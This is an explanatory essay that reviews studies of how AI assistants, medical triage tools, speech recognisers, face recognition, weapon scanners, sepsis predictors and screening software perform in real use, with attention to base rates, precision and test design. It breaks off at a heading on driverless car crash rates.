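Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually lacks the years of training that a radiologist brings to checking software's output, and nobody else reads the answer before they act on it. An assistant's errors do harm mainly when people act on them, so researchers test assistants by asking them questions and grading either the replies or the decisions people make after reading them.

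Assistants can mishear words, misunderstand a request, state something false, leave out a warning, or invent text that matches nothing anyone said.

### Medical questions for Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of voice assistants. The researchers gave 54 people written scenarios, such as having a headache while taking a blood thinner. They then took the description away, and participants questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes before saying what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that could follow from those actions. Participants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those decisions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused a death.

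| Assistant | Tasks | Decisions reached | Potentially harmful decisions | Harmful share of tasks | Harmful share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |

Alexa looks by far the safest when harmful decisions are counted per task, but only because it rarely gave a usable answer. The gap narrows when they are counted as a share of all decisions, and Alexa's 11 decisions are too few to rank it. An assistant that never answered would have a perfect score per task and no decisions from which to calculate the other rate, even though a person who turned to it in an emergency would have lost five minutes.

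The transcripts show how the harmful decisions came about. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks would be safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Another described a man who clutched his chest and fell down. Siri garbled the sentence, so the participant asked only what to do if a guy falls down, leaving out the clutched chest, the main sign of a heart attack, and found advice about ordinary falls.

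A third participant wanted to know whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa correctly defined each word but failed to answer a further question. Its replies contained no false statements, yet the participant decided that the combination was safe.

Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 harmful cases in detail. They attributed the harm to the assistant alone in 13 cases, the user alone in 20, and both in 11. In 24 cases, the person had started with a complete and correct question. After the assistant failed to understand them, several people simplified their questions by dropping details, so a better first reply might also have prevented some of the users' mistakes.

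The researchers wrote scenarios they knew were beyond the assistants' abilities, and the harm ratings are for the worst case. The results are therefore better evidence of how conversations go wrong than of how often they did in 2018.

### Misheard and invented speech

Bickmore and colleagues recruited only native English speakers because a pilot study had found that the assistants misheard non-native speakers extremely often. Their results therefore exclude the users most at risk from mishearing.

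Speech recognisers also make more errors with some native speakers than with others. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with 42 white and 73 black Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 19 percent for white speakers and 35 percent for black speakers. An average over all users would have hidden that gap, and a developer who tested mostly on white speakers would have underestimated the error rate for black speakers.

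Invented sentences can be harder to notice than garbled words, which often look wrong. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38 percent of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent story. Whisper produces text that is likely given both the sound and the preceding words. During a long pause, the sound provides little information, so the output depends more on what usually comes next in the training data. People with aphasia pause more, and their transcripts contained more inventions.

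A rate of 1 percent per clip can become a much higher rate per document. If a consultation consists of 60 short clips, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing invented text, about 45 percent of consultations would contain some. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, and that the tool's maker deleted the recordings. Without them, a doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes could check it only against memory.

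When Koenecke's team reran the affected clips in December 2023, most of the invented text no longer appeared. Developers have since replaced or heavily changed the speech recognisers in both studies, so neither error rate applies to a current product.

### False statements and missing warnings

An assistant can't mishear a typed question, but it can still give a wrong answer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that plausible errors are more dangerous than obvious ones, because people rarely adopt a system that looks broken. Serious failures may also be too rare to undo the trust that good answers build. Citations can add to the problem when the cited document doesn't support the claim. Their paper has no new data, but its argument is consistent with the experiments in which citations made doctors more willing to accept bad advice.

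The most detailed account of what goes wrong in medical answers comes from a study in Britain's National Health Service. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave the coded health records of 277 real patients to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights, and had it find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do. An experienced clinician then graded the output.

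The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. Judged on that alone, it was right about 96 percent of patients. But it identified every problem and proposed the right response, or correctly found nothing to do, for only 47 percent. The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in incomplete information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages the disease |
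| Standard guidelines applied to the wrong patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart medicine in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding of how British care works | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths, which together made up the right dose, as a duplicate |
| False facts | 25 | Describing a heart medicine as an opioid |
| A sensible goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once when the dose should come down gradually |

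False facts caused only one failure in seven. A reference book of medicines would have corrected the model's opioid claim about a brand called Monomil XL. For other patients, the model described the same brand as a calcium channel blocker and as containing clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. Looking up amitriptyline would not have helped if the model already knew about the drug but failed to consider how a patient would come off it.

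Normand and colleagues also had a clinician grade the harm each failure would do if somebody followed the recommendation without checking it. About 48 percent of the failures would do no harm, and 44 percent would do mild harm. Roughly 13 failures would do moderate harm and one would do severe harm, but none was likely to kill. The output was imperfect for 53 percent of patients, but at most about 5 percent would have faced moderate or severe harm. The researchers caution that there may be fewer chances for disaster in reviewing long-term medicines than in emergency care.

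Both percentages depend on the method. Two thirds of the patients came from groups chosen for complicated prescriptions, which probably made the model look worse than it would on ordinary patients. But the clinician saw the model's output before judging the case, which probably made the model look better. The researchers also ran the same records ten times, and only 14 percent of patients got highly consistent results.

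Chatbots' answers about voting more often leave out something important than state something false. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026) asked six chatbots questions about voting in ten American states, in English and Spanish, and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources. In English, 16 percent of replies to ordinary voters' questions were correct but omitted something important, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity, and another 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. In Spanish, outdated or wrong replies rose to 18 percent, and accurate and complete replies fell from 71 to 55 percent.

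OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89 percent of the English questions accurately and completely, and Muse Spark 61 percent. When a question contained a false claim about fraud or voting machines, all six chatbots usually refuted it, although Muse Spark and Gemini each gave an unclear or hedging reply about a fifth of the time. None endorsed such claims more than 4 percent of the time. This may be because developers have had years of warnings about election conspiracy theories. A change to one state's rules on postal ballots gets far less attention, but a voter who is misinformed about it can lose their vote.

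Assistants make similar errors when asked about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in October 2025 in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

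### Members of the public with a chatbot

Graders see the whole reply and know the right answer, but users must decide what to ask and which part of the reply to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost as a result. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

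When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models' answers included one in 66 to 73 percent of cases, and participants included one in their own final answers less than 35 percent of the time. The exchange between user and model therefore reduced the models' success by roughly a quarter, and about half of the remainder was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

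Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the missing symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

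The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups chose the right level of care about 43 percent of the time, and all tended to underestimate the urgency. The chatbots therefore gave no measurable advantage over ordinary searching, although they contained more medical knowledge than their users had.

Tests without real users would have missed this. The models scored above 80 percent on some sets of medical exam questions, while people using the models scored below 20 percent on the same conditions. When another language model played the patient, it identified a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and its scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

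The 2024 trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. A newer model that asks more questions before it answers could elicit some of the symptoms people didn't mention. It would help less when people read the right suggestion but left it out of their answers. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might read more carefully or be too frightened to.

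### Emergencies and crises

People can ask an assistant about a recipe and then about chest pain, so one product can move in and out of safety-critical use within a single conversation. A bad recipe may ruin a meal. But if an assistant tells someone with failing lungs to wait a day, or states the wrong dose of a drug and the person takes it, it may be too late to correct the error by the time anyone notices it.

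OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the team ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 percent), it chose a less urgent option than it should have.

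All 64 responses came from only four cases, covering two illnesses with and without test results. For a severe asthma attack, 28 of 32 responses underestimated the urgency. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 of 32 did. In the asthma case, the software noted a warning sign in the patient's carbon dioxide level but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never underestimated the urgency. Including those responses lowers the overall rate of underestimation from 52 to 17 percent.

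The answer format also affects the measured error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic versions of the same four emergencies. With the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer and banned follow-up questions, 17 percent of answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. It was 21 percent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

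Every free answer that counted as a failure had recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so the graders had to place these answers under 24 to 48 hours. Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if another sign appeared, which is sensible in a conversation but gets no credit in a single-turn test. Not all of these failures were due to the scoring, because same-day care may still be too late for an asthmatic who is running out of breath. In a separate experiment with a different description of an asthma attack, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 25 times when it had to pick a letter and succeeded all 25 times when it answered in its own words.

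Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they can't say how it would have done in free conversation, but their results show that a single percentage for missed emergencies means little without the test format that produced it. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that settings which made a model's answers more repeatable did not stop it from underestimating urgent symptoms described in Japanese.

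ChatGPT Health can show people in a mental health crisis a banner with a suicide helpline number. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, although normal results have no bearing on the risk of suicide. Across 14 suicide-related cases it appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Voice assistants had a similar weakness years earlier. *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, a study of how well they understood the names of medicines, cites earlier research in which four of them did not consistently recognise statements such as "I want to commit suicide" as emergencies.

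Assistants that can act pose a further risk, because a misreading may change something before anyone has read a reply. Siri's alarm misled its owner but was harmless. An assistant that can reorder medicines or cancel appointments could make the same kind of mistake with worse results.

### Why a failed answer is not a harm

Testers choose difficult questions for assistants, as they do for vision models, so the failure rates don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. De la Fuente and her co-authors chose states with lawsuits, past controversies and recent changes to their election rules, and they warn against treating their results as typical of the country. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, deliberately included cases with misleading clues.

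An assistant's failure rate also depends on what graders count as a failure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. When it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate was 90 percent.

Results go out of date quickly. In 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the answers from five models inaccurate, including a claim by Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate, but their answers were still often incomplete and directed voters to their state's official website less than half the time. Even a current model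 may behave differently in a test than in the product people use. De la Fuente and her co-authors reached five of the six chatbots through developers' interfaces, which may lack some of the safeguards in the consumer versions.

People don't always follow the advice, either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, includes a study in which 53 percent of patients whom the software classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tools in the review underestimated urgency in 2 to 17 percent of cases, and no study attributed a serious injury to the software. That is reassuring, but one of the studies covered 877 assessments, and by the rule of three, even if none of them led to a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 290.

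Better answers may not improve health much. Normand and colleagues cite a trial covering 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians with a language model made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but patients' own reports of how they fared barely differed. A second Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, counted treatment failures directly. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0 percent of the others, and the trial couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from none. In both trials the software advised clinicians rather than patients, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when people ask for advice at home.

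Most tests of assistants also lack a comparison group without a chatbot, which Bean and colleagues included, so nobody can tell whether an assistant causes delays or prevents them. Suppose 10,000 people with an emergency consult an assistant, and 500 of them would have waited too long without it. The assistant wrongly tells 17 percent to wait, but nine in ten of those go to hospital anyway, so 170 wait. Of the 8,300 who get the right advice, 1 percent ignore it, which adds 83. The total is 253, about half as many as would have waited without the assistant, even though it gave 1,700 dangerous answers. If it gave the wrong advice to 52 percent and people behaved in the same way, 568 would wait, which is more than the original 500.

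## Accuracy claimed and accuracy in use: hospital software, face recognition and gun detection

Hospitals, police forces and schools often choose detection software on the strength of its test scores. Researchers have since checked several hospital products thoroughly in use, but evidence about face recognition is patchier and evidence about gun detectors is scarce. Buyers in all three fields may find that most alarms are false even when the test scores were accurate, largely because the illnesses, people or guns the software looks for are rare among the cases it checks.

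### One armed person in 100,000

Suppose that one in every 100,000 people who enter a building has a gun, and that a scanner is 99 percent accurate in both directions. It raises an alarm for 99 percent of armed people and stays silent for 99 percent of everyone else. Over ten million entries, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Unarmed | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
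| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are real, so 99.9 percent are false. The share of alarms that are real is the scanner's precision:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of armed people the scanner detects (its sensitivity), and f is the share of unarmed people who set it off. With b = 0.00001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.01, precision is about 0.001.

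A scanner that never missed a gun would barely improve on this, because it would add only one real alarm to the 99. Cutting f to 1 in 10,000 would help far more, leaving about 1,000 false alarms and making 9 percent of all alarms real. At the original 1 in 100, a school with 1,000 pupils would have ten false alarms every morning and an armed pupil once in 100 school days. Guards would search about 1,000 unarmed pupils before they reached the armed one.

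A second check can make a weak alarm more reliable. Before the scan, the odds that a person is armed are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 99 here, to about 1 to 1,000. If a guard who is also 99 percent accurate in both directions then looks at the image and confirms the alarm, the odds rise to about 1 to 10. This calculation holds only if the guard's mistakes are independent of the scanner's, and they may not be, since an umbrella that the software misclassifies as a rifle may also look like one to the guard.

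### Scanners and cameras

New York City tried walk-through scanners made by Evolv in subway stations in 2024 and published the results. In 2,749 scans there were 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. The false-alarm rate was 4.3 percent, and about 9 percent of the alarms were for a weapon. The figures don't show how many weapons got through, because finding out would have meant searching people the scanners had cleared.

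In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Its complaint described a 2022 school stabbing in which a student used a seven-inch knife that had got past the scanner. According to the complaint, a more sensitive setting meant to catch such knives produced a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts. The BBC had reported in 2022 that the scanners missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 test walk-throughs. The test was very small, but its results were enough to refute the claim that the scanners would detect all weapons.

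Other products look for guns in video from a school's existing cameras. In October 2025, one made by Omnilert raised an alert about a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. The district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support.

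Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, since the software is meant to flag possible weapons for people to review. That is a fair defence of the detector, and the reviewers did correct its error. But the correction didn't reach everyone who could act on the alert, so it didn't protect the boy. Nine months earlier, Omnilert's software had failed to detect the gun of a student who shot another student dead at Antioch High School in Nashville. The district said the shooter had been too far from the cameras. An error rate can't be calculated from these two incidents. It would require a count of every alert, including those that reviewers dismissed, and of everyone the cameras filmed.

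### Searching for a face among millions

When police search for a face, the software compares it with every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's collection of mugshots. The base rate of true matches is extremely low. If the culprit is one of 12 million people in the gallery, software that correctly identifies 99 percent of matches and 99 percent of non-matches would still return about 120,000 innocent people.

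Commercial algorithms are much better than that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives one in a million as the default false match rate when the software compares two photographs. At that rate, each search of a gallery of 12 million would produce an average of 12 false matches. To keep false matches down to one search in 1,000, an algorithm searching that gallery must make no more than about one false match in 12 billion comparisons.

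The best face recognition algorithms make very few errors when they search good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of people who were in the gallery, at a setting where 1 in 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including one with 12 million identities. The announcement gave no error rates for those tests.

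If police work resembled these tests, false matches would be a minor problem. In 10,000 searches with the culprit in the gallery half the time, software with NEC's error rates would find about 4,990 culprits and return an innocent person in only five of the other searches.

Investigators often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. NIST reported in 2018 that the best algorithms had error rates below 0.2 percent on good portraits in a gallery of 12 million. For at least 10 percent of images, though, age or poor quality lowered the match scores so much that correct matches could not be distinguished by score from false ones, and a person had to decide. A strict threshold would throw out many of those correct matches.

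Investigators can avoid losing them by setting no threshold. NIST (2020) distinguishes "identification", which returns only candidates above a threshold, from "investigation", which sets the threshold to zero. A search without a threshold returns the most similar faces however poor the resemblance, so if the culprit isn't in the gallery, every candidate is innocent. In the example above, the same algorithm would then rank an innocent person first in at least 5,000 of the 10,000 searches instead of five. A bigger gallery also makes the mistake harder to spot, because the closest stranger among 12 million people will usually look more like the culprit than the closest among 10,000.

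Face recognition errors put some people at greater risk than others. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 test of nearly 200 algorithms, most of which varied in accuracy between demographic groups. As with speech recognisers, the error rate can be low on average but much higher for some groups.

### From a candidate to an arrest

After one such search, in August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. An employee of the sheriff's office had run grainy surveillance photographs through face-recognition software, and a restaurant worker had then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, police obtained the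 warrant on only those two pieces of evidence. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents Dillon in the lawsuit he filed in June 2026.

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software had given the match a similarity score of 93 percent. The score measures only how alike two images are by one company's formula, so it does not mean there was a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the suspect. That chance also depends on the size of the gallery and on whether the culprit is in it. The algorithms came from Idemia, whose later software topped the NIST tests.

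The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to, because it tested for the same resemblance as the software. A witness's choice is strong evidence when police have some other reason to suspect the person, such as a car seen near the restaurant. Here the software had picked Dillon from a huge gallery because he looked like the man in the photographs. A witness who remembered that man would find Dillon familiar whether or not Dillon was guilty.

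Better evidence was available, and because it didn't depend on anyone's face, it could have exposed the error. According to the ACLU of Florida, the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away and denied ever visiting the town. A search of number-plate records had also found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* describes a woman who lost her job after a similar arrest. When she was released, she had to find her way home from halfway across the country without a phone or money. Randal Reid of Georgia spent several days in jail over thefts in Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports a $200,000 settlement. According to the article, his lawsuit accused the sheriff's office of having no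 formal policy on face recognition, although the office had used the technology since at least 2019.

The dozen or so known cases are a minimum, since a suspect may never learn that a face search led police to them. Without a count of searches, these cases can't be turned into a rate. NIST's figures have a precise denominator, but they leave out how investigators use the search results.

### An alarm for sepsis

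Hospitals keep records that police forces lack, so researchers can count both alarms and outcomes. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, kills many hospital patients, though early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the records company Epic Systems released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

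Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. Its AUC was 0.63. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 12 percent. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. Doctors also learned nothing new from many of the correct alarms. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

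In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The score can therefore look accurate on old records and still come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments.

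Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the two teams had measured different things. The choice of sepsis definition matters for other models too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to 198,494 patient encounters and found that one model's performance varied substantially with the definition.

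Epic's other models did not all fall short. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of its software:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
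| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The drop for end-of-life care is partly due to which patients were studied. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who are more alike than patients in general and are harder to rank. The model scored 0.82 in the third study, which covered people aged 65 and over.

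### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old model at every site. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60 percent of cases, precision rose from 7–14 percent with the old model to 13–26 percent with the new one.

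This is an improvement, but between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The base rate of sepsis explains much of this. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a precision of 20 percent. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a precision of 26 percent, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

Staff also see more alarms than these figures suggest, because the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. If each prediction is counted separately, hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction at three hospitals near Boston. Counting by prediction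 lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24.

Counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is in use, because it relies on hindsight. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began and ignored earlier false alarms. A nurse on the ward doesn't know when those eight hours start. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce their number, lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. This was probably because early false alarms muted later true ones. The Boston hospitals used the model without local tuning, so a tuned version might do better.

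### Eye scans in Thai clinics

The sepsis model gave too many wrong answers, whereas eye-screening software in Thailand often gave no answer. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google had trained a model that detected the damage in photographs with more than 90 percent accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use it in 11 clinics.

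Nurses there photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model rejected images below a set quality, which made up more than a fifth of the total, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. If software rejects 20 images in 100 and correctly reads 90 percent of the rest, its accuracy is 90 percent when the rejected images are left out, but only 72 of the 100 images get a correct answer.

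Refusing to judge a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but it can inconvenience patients. Clinics told the affected patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

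*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a clinical study in the same national programme, reports more favourable results for the model's reading of images. The study followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The model detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked its work, and both had false-alarm rates of about 5 percent. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so the model could match specialists at reading images and still disrupt a clinic that struggled to take them.

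### A randomised trial of breast screening

None of these studies shows whether patients fared better because of the software. The Swedish MASAI trial came closer by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and scored each scan's risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, which reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

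Some small tumours found at screening would never have caused illness, so counting the cancers detected isn't enough to judge such a change. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

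The trial found 82 interval cancers in the group using the new method and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some reports describe this as a 12 percent reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial's designers set out to show that the new method was no more than 20 percent worse, and the results met that standard.

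In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, but the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early and others may have been harmless, and only longer follow-up can show which. Even so, MASAI is much stronger evidence than a laboratory score, because it measured how well software and radiologists together performed on ordinary patients and compared the results with the existing service.

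### Carrying a result to another site

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A country where only one radiologist reads each scan might gain more in accuracy but save less work. Distribution shift could also change the software's error rate.

The sepsis studies found large differences between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. With the second model, the alarm threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If both had used a threshold of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases and Emory more.

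Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10 percent of Emory's. A hospital that takes blood more slowly could get less protection from the same software.

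A hospital can measure the software's error rate on its own patients by running it silently before anyone acts on its alerts, as the Boston hospitals did. This also prevents the alerts from changing which patients get tests and antibiotics, and therefore which patients count as having sepsis. But a silent run can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, and the Boston data covered only eleven weeks.

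In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices that US regulators had cleared by July 2023. Only six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and only three reported patient outcomes. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300.

A system needs continued checking for misses after it goes into service, because nobody normally looks again at a case the software has cleared. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an approach evaluated for England's eye-screening programme, in which people review every positive result and a random 10 percent of the negative ones. The same check on a gun scanner at a school gate would mean searching a random one in ten of the pupils it had let through.

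## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless cars are better documented than hospital or police software. Waymo publishes its mileage, and police in the cities where it operates record human drivers' crashes, so researchers can compare its rate of harmful crashes with that of human drivers.

### How the comparison is built

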